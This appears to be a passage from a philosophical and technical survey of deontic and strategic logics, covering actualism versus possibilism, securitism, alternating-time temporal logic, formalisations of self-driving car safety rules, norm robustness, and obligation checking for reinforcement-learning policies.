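Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he is not going to write. He is not going to write, but as long as he is still able to, possibilists deny that we can infer an unconditional obligation to decline. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, says that we could infer this if Procrastinate had no power over whether he writes. Michael Zimmerman argues that if the inference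 were valid in general, acting morally would be "ridiculously easy".

Advice poses a similar difficulty. A friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should surely tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that the best advice may be false. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This explains how a friend could be right to mislead Procrastinate, but it helps less when Procrastinate is deciding for himself, because he would have to decline while believing that he ought to accept.

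Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a case where only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but is afraid of flying and would not board. Telling Smith to buy the ticket seems to amount to telling him to waste money. Zimmerman replies that Smith controls whether he boards, and that what agents ought to do depends on what they can control, whether the reasons are moral or self-interested. This reply is consistent, but it will not make the advice seem less absurd to those who already find it absurd.

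### Excuses from one's own vices

Critics usually complain that actualism lets people escape obligations by being disposed to behave badly. On Goldman's 1976 version, Procrastinate has no obligation to produce a review, only because he would not write it. A more conscientious colleague with the same invitation, time and ability would have to accept.

The complaint is more serious when the lesser evil is terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today, but will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill somebody today, although he could easily refrain on both days. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he also ought to kill nobody over the two days, but they must still accept the first verdict.

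In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore uses a poisoning case to show that even a single choice can raise a problem for the simple actualist test. Alice is about to give Betty a glass of arsenic, which will kill her. She could instead give her water, drain cleaner or bleach. Drain cleaner or bleach would injure Betty severely without killing her. The test compares giving drain cleaner with not giving it. If Alice did not give it, she would give arsenic, so by this test she ought to give drain cleaner. By the same reasoning, she ought to give bleach. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that when we compare all the drinks at once, she ought to give water. But then we need a reason to prefer the full comparison to the two-way one.

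Actualists can also make an obligation depend on something the agent freely does at the time. Nair shows this with a logic by Lou Goble, in which you ought to do A if the closest possible worlds where you do it are better than the closest ones where you do not. Take a wedding guest who would misbehave if he went, and rank the outcomes from best to worst:

1. He goes and behaves.
2. He stays at home and behaves.
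3. He goes and misbehaves.
4. He stays at home and misbehaves.

Suppose he stays at home. Whether he ought to have gone depends on how he behaves there, which is up to him. If he misbehaves, he ought to have gone, because the third outcome is better than the fourth. If he behaves, he ought to stay, because the second is better than the third.

Sven Ove Hansson, whom Nair quotes, argues that someone deciding whether to donate money should not consider how likely they are to donate it, because that would mean not treating both alternatives as open. A possibilist can likewise say that Procrastinate should not consider how likely he is to write the review. Actualists can reply that at m he is deciding whether to accept the review, not whether to write it, and that his later conduct is part of what he has to predict.

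Actualists can also answer that possibilists excuse vice in other cases. In an example from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. He could play tonight and still donate tomorrow, which would be just as good as reading and donating. Possibilists therefore permit him to play, even though playing will make him more selfish and he won't donate. Actualists require him to read.

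### What the agent can secure

Portmore's remedy is to stop treating anything the agent now controls as fixed. Dr Singh has two drugs, A and B. Together they will cure her patient, and either one alone will kill him. If he gets neither, he will live with a painful condition that nobody can then cure. She is about to form an intention to kill him by giving him only A. Given that she would not add B, it would be better not to give A. But Portmore argues that she ought to give both, and therefore ought to give A, because she has as much control over giving B as over giving A. Her murderous intention does not change this, since she could respond to her reasons and intend to cure him instead.

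Securitism avoids the worst results of simple actualism. Alice ought to give Betty water because she can decide to do so and would carry out the decision. Procrastinate cannot excuse himself by citing an unwillingness that he could overcome now. But he is still excused if no decision he could make today would last until the writing is due.

Vessel objects that securitism makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. In the review case, a professor who would stick to a decision to do the review has to accept and do it, while one who would not only has to decline. Vessel also objects that securitists fail to recognise moral vice in a wide range of cases. Portmore suggested in correspondence that Vessel should talk about people who freely and knowingly act morally or immorally, instead of virtuous and vicious people. Vessel answers that virtuous people may just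 be those who generally act morally, freely and knowingly.

In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen press the problem of excuses with the case of Gabi, a gamer. She has $500, with which she could save three lives tomorrow. If she keeps the money overnight, she will be able to save them by deciding to, but she would buy a games console instead, whatever she intended today. Knowing this, she buys the console today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. If she can secure nothing better, securitists have to say that she has succeeded. If the three deaths would also be more painful after a day's delay, they have to say that she ought to buy it today.

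Securitists can reply that agents should treat future choices they cannot now secure like other people's choices, as facts to plan around. This is sensible advice for Gabi today, but it does not explain why she should escape criticism for needing it, when all she has to do is keep the money today and make the right decision tomorrow.

Securitism can also give an agent different obligations at different times. In an example adapted from Jacob Ross, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character. The best she can secure now is that in five years she will kill one person rather than two, though she will still be able to kill nobody then. Securitists say that her obligation now is to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she will have an obligation to kill nobody. Ross proposes that at every time an agent ought to do the best they can at that time, holding fixed only what is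 not up to them then. This removes the obligation to kill. A securitist may answer that Ross concedes too much to possibilism, since nothing Sally does now can secure that she kills nobody.

### Two oughts

Timmerman and Cohen respond by accepting two oughts. The first concerns the best the agent can do over time, and the second concerns what the agent should do now, given their failings. Suppose no decision Procrastinate makes today would last. He should accept and write according to the first ought, but decline according to the second. The second guides his action, but following it does not clear him of blame.

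They offer two versions. On the dual-obligation version, both oughts are obligations. The action-guiding obligation is to take the best course under the agent's present control. The other is what that obligation would be now if the agent had always met such obligations and had the character this would have produced. If a lifetime of meeting his action-guiding obligations would have made Procrastinate's decisions reliable, he has an obligation of the second kind to accept and write. On the single-obligation version, the only obligation is the possibilist one, and the action-guiding ought concerns what the agent has most practical reason to do.

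The versions differ for someone who comes into existence as a fully formed adult, with Procrastinate's character but no past. On the dual version, this person had no earlier obligations to meet, so both obligations are to decline. On the single version, the person still has an obligation to accept and write.

The dual version allows obligations to conflict, which many philosophers want to avoid. Timmerman and Cohen reply that any such conflict results from the agent's past wrongdoing. A possibilist may still doubt that an obligation that does not guide action is the one possibilists were defending. Hybridists and securitists both tell this Procrastinate to decline, but hybridists also say he has failed to do something he ought to do.

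### Is a strategy the agent will abandon an option?

Both sides can agree about what Procrastinate is able to do. Goldman distinguished two senses of ability. In the first, an agent can carry out a sequence of actions if they can take the first step, would then be able to take the second, and so on to the end. Procrastinate can accept the review and write it in this sense. In the second, an agent can do something later only if a present desire to do it would be enough for them to do it. If his decisions fade, Procrastinate cannot write the review in this second sense.

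According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is about which kind of ability makes something an option for moral purposes. Possibilists use the step-by-step kind, while securitists and most actualists require something close to the other kind. Jackson and Pargetter also count the step-by-step kind, which is why they say both that Procrastinate ought to accept and write and that he ought to decline.

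Portmore suggested to Vessel that securitism might count as a form of possibilism with a new account of which courses of action are available to an agent. Vessel was sceptical, but Portmore later named a successor theory "rationalist possibilism". On the tree, possibilists and securitists both tell Procrastinate to choose the best strategy on his list and take its first step. He ought to accept if the list includes "accept, then write", which has a value of 10; otherwise he ought to decline, because the best remaining value is 2. "Accept, then write" guarantees a review whether or not it is on the list, so they disagree about whether a strategy that Procrastinate will abandon is one of his options.

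## How much a guarantee may assume about other agents

Professor Procrastinate could fail only through his own later choices, but most agents also depend on others, who can make a strategy fail even when the agent follows it perfectly.

Suppose two cars arrive at a crossroads with no signs. At each step, a driver who has not yet crossed can go or wait. If both go at the same step, they collide.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
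|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | collision | car 1 crosses |
| Car 1 waits | car 2 crosses | nobody crosses |

If car 2 may do anything, car 1 can rule out a collision only by waiting until car 2 has crossed, and car 2 might never move. If car 1 may assume that car 2 always gives way, it can drive straight on. With many cars at the junction, we can also ask how many, and which ones, must obey a rule for all of them to cross safely.

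### Whatever the others do

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) assumes nothing about the other agents. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed it to reason about what a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring about. *From ATL to Stit Theory* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) describes its semantics on a concurrent game structure. In this structure, each agent has one or more actions at every state, all agents act at once, and their combined actions determine the next state.

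An agent's strategy may again depend on the whole past, and a joint strategy for a coalition C consists of one strategy for each member. Its outcomes from a state q are all the infinite sequences of states that can unfold from q while the members of C keep to their strategies and everybody else does anything at all. ATL has three basic statements about ability:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X A is true at q if C has a joint strategy that makes A true at the next state on every outcome.
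- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G A is true at q if C has a joint strategy that makes A true at every state, including q, on every outcome.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ A U B is true at q if C has a joint strategy that, on every outcome, makes B true at some point and A true at every state before that.

Since A has to hold on every outcome, the guarantee survives opponents who know the coalition's strategy and want it to fail.

At the crossroads, car 1 can enforce "there is never a collision" by letting car 2 go first. It cannot enforce "there is no collision until car 1 has crossed, and car 1 does cross", because whenever it goes, car 2 may go at the same step. The two cars can enforce this together. The empty coalition can enforce only what is unavoidable, and all the agents together can bring about any possible course of events, because their combined strategies determine a single outcome.

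In such a model, the agents' combined actions fully determine the next state, so chance has to be modeled as an agent. On the five-history tree, the coin would be a second player with the actions "heads" and "tails". The bettor can enforce heads only together with the coin. ATL treats the coin as it would treat an enemy, so the odds don't affect what the bettor can enforce.

### Keeping a strategy or dropping it

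ATL also assumes very little about the coalition itself. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga show this in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* with a single agent, *a*, that sometimes needs a shared resource. The system starts in state q1, where the agent does not have the resource. The agent can wait, which leaves the system in q1, or take the resource, which moves it to q2. The only move from q2 leads to q3, where the agent has permanently lost the resource.

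The proposition p means "a has the resource". The designer wants a to be able to get the resource whenever it likes, and writes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X p, which means that a can ensure that, at every state, a can have the resource at the next one. This is true at q1. If a always waits, the system stays in q1, where the inner statement ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X p is true because a could take the resource. ATL evaluates the inner statement by letting a drop the strategy "always wait" and pick another. The formula is therefore true even though a keeps its access to the resource forever only by never taking it.

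Ågotnes and colleagues define two variants in which strategies are irrevocable. When an agent adopts a strategy, they delete from the model every action the strategy does not prescribe, and evaluate nested statements in what remains. In the first variant, IATL, a strategy depends only on the current state. In the second, MIATL, they unroll the model into a tree before deleting anything, so a strategy can depend on the past. A two-step statement separates the variants:

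| Statement at q1 | ATL | IATL | MIATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a can have the resource next: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X p | true | true | true |
| a can ensure that next it can have the resource one step later: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X p | true | false | true |
| a can ensure that it can always have the resource next: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X p | true | false | false |

The two-step statement is true in ATL because a can wait under one strategy and then take the resource under another. With memory, "wait once, then take it" is a single strategy, so the statement is also true in MIATL. Without memory, a must do the same thing every time it is in q1, so it either waits forever or takes the resource immediately and then loses it. The third statement is false in both variants because no single strategy gives a the resource at every step.

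Once a coalition has committed to a strategy, it can enforce only what has become unavoidable. In both variants, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X A is therefore equivalent to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ X A, where ∅ is the empty coalition.

ATL suits agents that may change their minds, and Ågotnes and colleagues do not consider it wrong, but they point out that a controller is an irrevocable strategy. An ATL formula can correctly describe a car as always able to brake even if the car's software never brakes, so the formula does not guarantee that the car will brake.

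With several agents, irrevocability can also make a guarantee easier to obtain. Suppose a car has an emergency handle for its passenger, and the designer wants the car to ensure that the passenger can always stop it. In ATL, at each state the car's strategy reaches, the passenger must be able to stop the car whatever it does next, including disabling the handle. With irrevocable strategies, the passenger only has to be able to stop a car that keeps running its program, so the designer can rely on the program never disabling the handle.

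Strategy Logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman published in 2010, lets the author of a formula choose between these readings. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) describes logics of this kind as adding quantifiers over strategies to linear temporal logic, which describes single histories. Because strategies have names, one can state whether an agent keeps its strategy:

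- There is a strategy x such that, if a follows x, there is at every state a strategy y such that, if a switches to y, it has the resource next.
- There is a strategy x such that, if a follows x, it has the resource at the next step, at every state.

At q1, the first statement is true and the second is false. An intermediate logic, ATL with strategy contexts, lets agents either drop or keep their earlier strategies in nested statements.

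*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) makes the set of allowed strategies a parameter of ATL. This set can exclude any strategy that requires agents to act on information they lack, such as the blind agent's strategy for the light switch.

### How ATL fits into stit logic

*Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) translates ATL into a version of Horty's strategic logic. "C can enforce A" becomes "it is strategically possible that C sees to it that A", which is true if C has a joint strategy that guarantees A. A joint strategy admits a history if every member's strategy admits it. In the paper's definition, as in that of Adm(s, m), whether a strategy admits a history depends only on what the strategy prescribes at moments on that history.

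Translating ATL into strategic stit logic requires two assumptions that stit logicians do not usually make. Time must advance in steps, so that each history has the structure of the natural numbers, and the choices of all the agents together must determine a single next moment. Under these assumptions, ATL is a fragment of that logic.

Stit logic can also express a limit on how far agents can control each other's choices. *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)* (Broersen, 2009), a set of seminar slides, includes a principle called autonomy, under which a group can ensure that a separate group will see to something at the next step only by making that thing unavoidable. For example, you can lock a door so that nobody goes through it, but you can't ensure that someone who is free to enter will choose to stay out. A guarantee that depends on other agents choosing to comply therefore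 has to assume that they will.

### Putting the assumption into the guarantee

ATL's standard is too strict for many ordinary abilities. Broersen remarks that by this standard you apparently cannot open a door, because somebody might be holding it shut. Researchers who study reasoning about action call this the qualification problem. An action has its usual effect only in normal circumstances, and listing all of those circumstances is hard.

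Broersen's remedy borrows assume-guarantee reasoning from software engineers, who often use it to prove that a component works correctly if the components around it behave in a stated way. MOCHA, a program that checks ATL formulas, puts such assumptions into the model description. Broersen wants to express them in the logic itself, so that one can reason about them.

A guarantee can include an assumption about another agent by making the goal conditional. For example, car 1 ensures that if car 2 always gives way, car 1 gets across safely. But a conditional statement is also true if its condition is false. A tenant who promises to pay the rent if the landlord asks can keep the promise by changing his phone number so that the landlord can't ask. Similarly, a strategy may satisfy a conditional goal by making it impossible for the other agent to comply.

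Conditional guarantees can also be circular. If each car guarantees to wait provided that the other waits, both guarantees hold even when both cars go and collide. For safety properties, we can avoid this by having each car guarantee to obey its rule at every step as long as the other has obeyed its own at all earlier steps. Both cars then obey at the first step, because there are no earlier steps, and therefore at the second, and so on. This works because any violation of a safety property happens at a definite step. It does not work for liveness properties, since two cars that wait forever both satisfy "I will eventually go if you eventually go."

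### Rules that everybody obeys

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies on the assumption that other drivers follow the same rules. It is a proposal for self-driving cars from Mobileye, at the time a division of Intel, and its rules would lead to zero accidents if every car in traffic followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, list six rules, which in paraphrase are:

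1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and do not take it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can prevent without causing another.
6. When changing lanes, you need not hold out for a perfect gap.

Mobileye expressed its proposal in equations of motion, which give the minimum safe distances between cars and the responses required of drivers. For example, if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the car behind must do the same within a fixed delay. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate four of the rules into Horty's logic for single choices. They leave out the fourth and fifth, which they consider too vague. In this logic, as with strategies, an agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal choice guarantees A.

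*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) assumes that all agents work towards a common goal, so each history has the same value for every agent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider this consistent with the assumption in RSS that all cars follow the same rules. But the tree still contains histories in which other cars drive badly, and a choice guarantees A only if A is true in those histories too. Each car's obligations depend on everything the other cars could do, while the zero-accident claim covers only histories in which every car follows the rules.

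### Who has right of way?

The third rule shows how much a translation can reveal. Write p(α) for "car α drives through the contested area" and Give(β, α) for "car β gives way to car α". A car takes right of way if it drives through although at least one other car has not given way:

Take(α) = p(α) and not (Give(β, α) and Give(γ, α) and so on for every other car)

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first try the following rule, in which ⊙ means "ought" and cstit is the Chellas stit:

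For every car α: ⊙[α cstit: not Take(α)]

"Not Take(α)" is equivalent to "α does not drive through, or every other car gives way". Suppose α is sliding on a wet road and cannot help driving through. Then "α does not drive through" is false on every history. Since every optimal choice must guarantee the whole statement, it must guarantee that every other car gives way. The sliding car therefore ought to see to it that the others give way, although it cannot control whether they do.

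The sliding car cannot make others give way, so none of its choices guarantees the required result. At that moment the rule, read as a statement about what the car ought to do, is false. A designer who requires the rule to be true at all times therefore excludes slippery roads from the model.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the rule with a more passive one. Write g(α) for "α has right of way". Their final version of the third rule has two parts:

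- For every car α: ⊙[α cstit: G(if not g(α), then not p(α))]
- ⊙[all cars cstit: g(α) or g(β) or g(γ) and so on]

The first part forbids a car from ever driving through without right of way. The second, which is missing from the original wording, requires the cars as a group to give some car right of way, since otherwise none would move. If two cars wait for each other at the crossroads, they are jointly at fault under the second part, but it does not specify which of them should get right of way.

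The first part doesn't entirely remove the problem. "If not g(α), then not p(α)" is equivalent to "α does not drive through, or α has right of way". By the same argument, a car that cannot help driving through ought to see to it that it has right of way. This sounds milder than making everybody else give way, but it too may be beyond the car's control.

For the rule about the car in front, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a weaker obligation, which requires a car only to refrain from causing a collision. In stit logic, refraining from A means seeing to it that one does not deliberately see to it that A. If a collision is unavoidable, nobody deliberately sees to it, so the car meets the obligation. But the car also meets it with any choice that leaves a chance of avoiding the collision, and they expect a faster, lower-level controller to then avoid it. Under a right-of-way rule of this form,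 the sliding car would comply. A driver who barges in hoping that the others will brake would also comply, because the driver's choice does not guarantee that they fail to give way.

The sixth rule permits a car to change lanes without first ensuring that it stays out of the new lane until it has right of way. The third rule, however, forbids it to move over without right of way. If right of way always came at least one step before the car moved, every choice that satisfied the third rule would also keep the car out until it had right of way, so the car could never use the permission. As formalised, the two rules are compatible only if a car can sometimes gain right of way at the same moment it moves over. This may be a fair description of assertive driving, but it makes it harder to distinguish being given right of way from taking it.

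### Accidents between other cars

Under RSS, a self-driving car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and another car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that drivers can contribute to accidents they are not part of. If I keep braking for no reason, the car behind me has to brake too, and a third car may run into it.

Their argument uses a theorem about the deliberative stit. Let F be an accident between two other cars that α could help to bring about. RSS allows α to refrain from refraining from seeing to it that F. But in this logic, to refrain from refraining is to do, so:

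[α dstit: not [α dstit: not [α dstit: F]]] is equivalent to [α dstit: F]

In effect, then, RSS allows a car to bring about accidents between others.

RSS does have this gap, but the formula covers fewer cases than the examples suggest. A car deliberately sees to it that F only if its choice guarantees F. Repeated braking does not guarantee a crash further back, because the third driver may react in time. McNamara makes the same objection using a gunman and a gust of wind, where the wind plays the role of the third driver. A rule against contributing to accidents would have to cover choices that make an accident more likely without guaranteeing one.

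### How many agents have to comply

RSS leaves open what happens when some drivers break the rules. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, ask how much disobedience a set of rules can withstand. They note that a message may fail to reach an agent, an agent may benefit from breaking a rule, or a computer virus may break one for no good reason. Designers can try to make compliance beneficial or punish disobedience, but the right incentives do not always exist, and violations can be hard to detect.

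The model is a graph of states in which a single agent causes each transition. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one allowed transition out of every state. When only the members of a coalition C comply, we delete the forbidden transitions they cause and keep all other transitions. C is sufficient for an objective if the objective holds whenever at least the members of C comply. C is necessary if the objective holds only when all members of C comply.

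Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with four people at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

| Person | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer, PC |
| b | printer, scanner |
| c | scanner, PC |
| d | scanner |

People take turns, and certain background rules always hold. For example, nobody takes equipment they don't need. The rule under study requires anybody who has everything they need to release it all on their next turn. The objective is that, at every point, each person will eventually have everything they need.

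If a disobeys, a can keep the printer forever and b never gets it. If b disobeys, a may never get it. So a and b must both comply, but that is not sufficient, because c and d might each keep a scanner, leaving none for b. If either c or d also complies, everybody gets a turn. The sufficient coalitions are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and all four people.

The resilience of a rule is the largest number of people who can disobey it, whoever they are, without defeating the objective. Small changes to the example alter it:

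| People | Needs | Who has to comply | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | as above | a, b and at least one of c and d | 0 |
| b, c, d | as above | any two | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | one PC each | any two | 2 |

In the first case, one person's disobedience can be harmless or disastrous depending on who disobeys, and the resilience of 0 reflects the worst outcome. A designer who knows that a and b are reliable learns more from the list of sufficient coalitions than from this number. The number may also be misleading if people tend to disobey together. For example, a resilience of 2 offers little protection to four cars that run the same faulty software.

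More compliance can defeat an objective that requires something to remain possible, because an extra person's obedience may remove the only way for it to happen. For instance, if everybody obeyed a rule against driving on the hard shoulder, an ambulance might have no way through. Checking that a coalition is sufficient can therefore require checking every larger coalition as well. The general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

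Objectives that must hold on every path, such as the absence of collisions, are much easier to check. Each additional agent that complies can only remove paths, so the objective still holds, just as a strategy keeps every guarantee when it is restricted to fewer histories. Checking the case in which only the members of C comply is therefore enough, and it takes polynomial time.

The analysis assumes that each member of C complies at every step and that any other agent may disobey at any step. It therefore does not distinguish one lapse by an otherwise reliable agent from permanent disobedience, and it does not take into account why an agent disobeys. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose an enforcement system that takes the reason into account. It punishes trolls and ignores them when revising the rules, but treats some other disobedience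 as a sign that a rule needs changing. The sliding car would be a good candidate for the second response.

### While a component works correctly

Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, divide the states of each component of a system into green ones, which its specification allows, and red ones, which it does not. Their operator O_i expresses what holds while component i works correctly:

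O_i A is true if A is true in every state of the whole system in which component i is in a green state.

O_i A does not imply A, since i may currently be in a red state. The operator obeys the same KD45 principles as Müller's strategic necessity. Another principle links different components. If A can be true while i works correctly, then this remains so in every state where j works correctly. This principle holds because whether a state is green does not depend on the system's current state.

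Colours attach to states rather than histories, so a component that has misbehaved and since returned to a green state counts as working correctly, even if the damage remains. To prevent this, a designer has to keep the component red until the damage is repaired or, as Lomuscio and Sergot suggest, colour whole runs of the system instead.

They combine the colours with a logic of knowledge, in which an agent knows A if A is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the present one. They then define agent i as knowing A, on the assumption that j works correctly, if A is true in every such state where j is green. This "knowledge" can be false if j is not working correctly.

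Their example is a sender that transmits a single bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever. If an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, however unreliable the channel is.

Now suppose the receiver may malfunction and acknowledge a bit it has never received. The sender then no longer knows from an acknowledgement that the receiver has the bit. It can still conclude this by assuming that the receiver works correctly, but it cannot tell from the acknowledgement whether that assumption is true. It is less harmful if the receiver gets the bit but sometimes fails to acknowledge it. The sender may have to wait longer, but any acknowledgement that arrives is still reliable.

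Lomuscio and Sergot also consider adding a controller that monitors the channel and blocks false acknowledgements. If the controller works correctly, an acknowledgement that gets through shows once more that the receiver knows the bit, even if the receiver is faulty. The sender then relies on the controller instead of the receiver, which is an improvement only if the controller is less likely to fail.

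## Treating a reinforcement-learning policy as a strategy with obligations

On the five-history tree, ranking strategies by dominance gives the agent no obligations beyond what is unavoidable. A reinforcement-learning agent's strategies can also be ranked by expected value, because its model gives the probability of each outcome and its rewards give each history a value. Training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest expected value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a deontic logic on this ranking, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), so that designers could work out what an agent ought to do from the rewards they had given it. The values can stand for anything, so the logic is not tied to utilitarian ethics despite its name.

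### Ranking choices by expected value

EAU gives each choice K at a moment m a quality, Q(K). If no real decision lies ahead, Q(K) is the average value of the histories in K, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise we work backwards from later moments:

Q(K) = the sum, over every next moment m′ that K can lead to, of Pr(m′ | m) × (the highest quality of any choice at m′)

On the five-history tree, K3 is worth 7.0 and K4 is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. K1 always leads to m′, where K3 is the better choice, so K1 is worth 7.0. K2 is worth 7.5.

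An agent ought to see to it that A if every choice of the highest quality guarantees A. Here K2 is the only choice of the highest quality, and it guarantees B, so the agent ought to see to it that B. The agent has no obligation to see to it that H, because the coin may land tails.

Expected value also deals with McNamara's complaint about the promise you can keep only by driving. If a crash is unlikely enough, driving has the higher expected value, so you ought to drive. But you have no obligation to see to it that you arrive, because another driver could hit you. You ought to see to it that you arrive with at least a certain probability, which EAU can express because its obligations can contain PCTL statements. On the tree, the agent ought to see to it that H has a probability of at least 0.5. It has no obligation to seek out the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, because that bet is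 worth less.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, as in the choice of 0.5 over 0.51. They answer that engineers often derive the thresholds from component failure rates and a wider case for what counts as acceptable.

An agent's obligations in EAU never conflict, because they all come from the same set of best choices and no choice guarantees both A and not-A. Two agents' obligations cannot conflict either. If one agent ought to ensure A and another ought to ensure not-A, both could carry out their best choices together, and A would be both true and false in the resulting history. In EAU, anyone who ought to do both A and B also ought to do A, a principle that Jackson and Pargetter have to reject.

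### From the next choice to the whole policy

Under the one-step ought, we rank the agent's choices by assuming that it will choose well later. But when we work out what a choice guarantees, we count every history in it, including those on which the agent chooses badly later.

Suppose h1 is worth 10 instead of 7. K1 is now the best choice, but only because K3 is available afterwards. The agent ought to take K1, but it has no one-step obligation to see to it that A, because K1 also contains h2 and h3. In the same position, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the review but has no one-step obligation to see to it that anybody writes it.

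In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a strategic ought. They define it as Horty does, except that they call a strategy optimal if every choice it permits, at every moment, is of the highest quality at that moment. With h1 worth 10, π1 is optimal and the agent strategically ought to see to it that A. With the original values, π2 is optimal and the agent strategically ought to see to it that B. π5 admits the same histories from m as π2, but it is not optimal, because it permits the inferior K4 at m′. Like Horty's theory, this one is possibilist, so Procrastinate's obligation does not depend on how likely he is to write the review.

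Reinforcement learning uses Richard Bellman's definition of the best action in a state, which is the action with the highest expected reward if the agent acts optimally from then on. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if a history's value is its discounted sum of rewards, the optimal choices in the tree are the Bellman-optimal actions in the MDP. A standard algorithm for solving MDPs therefore also finds an optimal strategy, and we can work out the agent's obligations from what that strategy guarantees.

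### Checking an obligation

The tree may be infinite, so the program that checks strategic obligations works on the MDP:

1. It finds the optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of its possible successors.
2. It deletes every action that the policy does not take.
3. It passes what remains to Storm, an existing program that decides whether a PCTL formula is true in the starting state.

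After the deletions, each state has only one action, so chance alone determines the next state. The result is a Markov chain, in which every event in the formula has a definite probability. The runs of this chain are the histories that the optimal strategy admits. The earlier checker, for the one-step ought, restricts only the first action and keeps all later ones.

The strategic checker assumes that there is only one optimal policy and breaks ties if there are several, so it can report obligations that the agent does not have. If h1 were worth 7.5, K1 and K2 would be equally good, and the checker would report an obligation to see to it that A or an obligation to see to it that B, depending on how it broke the tie. The agent has neither obligation under the definition, because no letter is true under both optimal strategies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopted the assumption for simplicity and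 note that the checker could test all the optimal policies instead, as their one-step checker tests all the optimal first actions. They also use the strategic checker on an obligation that takes effect only after the drone has slipped off course.

### The drone and the playground

In *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) give the hospital drone 10 points for reaching the hospital and subtract 1 point in every other cell. The drone moves in its chosen direction with a 70% chance and in each of the other three directions with a 10% chance. The policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route and almost always crosses the playground. A policy that avoids the playground has to take a route almost twice as long, and even the safest one avoids it with a probability of about 0.998.

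To meet the requirement of avoiding the playground with probability at least 0.75, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy instead of the rewards. They use stochastic policies, which give each action a probability in each state. With four actions in each of 16 cells, a policy consists of 64 numbers. For each number, they calculate how a small change would affect the chance of avoiding the playground (the probability gradient) and the expected reward (the utility gradient). They then compare three ways of finding a better policy:

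- **Line search** mixes the safest policy with the reward-optimal one in 100 steps and picks the best mixture that meets the requirement.
- **The average gradient** starts from the reward-optimal policy and follows the average of the two gradients.
- **The alternating gradient** follows the probability gradient while the policy is below the threshold and the utility gradient while it is above.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
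|---|---|---|
| Reward-optimal | about 0.01 | about 142 |
| Line search | almost 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | almost 1 | just below 110 |
| Alternating gradient | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

Line search did not improve on the safest policy. As the mixture moved towards the reward-optimal policy, its utility fell at first and recovered only after about 40 steps. By about step 50, it no longer met the requirement. The average gradient ignores the threshold. Here it produced a policy much safer than the designers had asked for, but with lower utility. In another task it might fail to meet the requirement. The alternating gradient lost about a sixth of the original utility and did best of the three, although its advantage depends on the settings. In a test of different learning rates and numbers of derivatives, the policies that met the requirement had utilities between about 107 and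 119. The runs that updated only one derivative at a time stayed close to the reward-optimal policy, and their chance of avoiding the playground stayed at 0.01.

The alternating method also oscillates around the threshold, so designers have to stop it at a policy that meets the requirement and check that policy. Abbas and colleagues estimate that the process takes about 90 seconds (roughly 300 updates of 0.3 seconds each) and suggest that an agent could adapt to a new obligation while in use. In another experiment, agents explored unfamiliar grids while a shield blocked actions that would violate their obligation.

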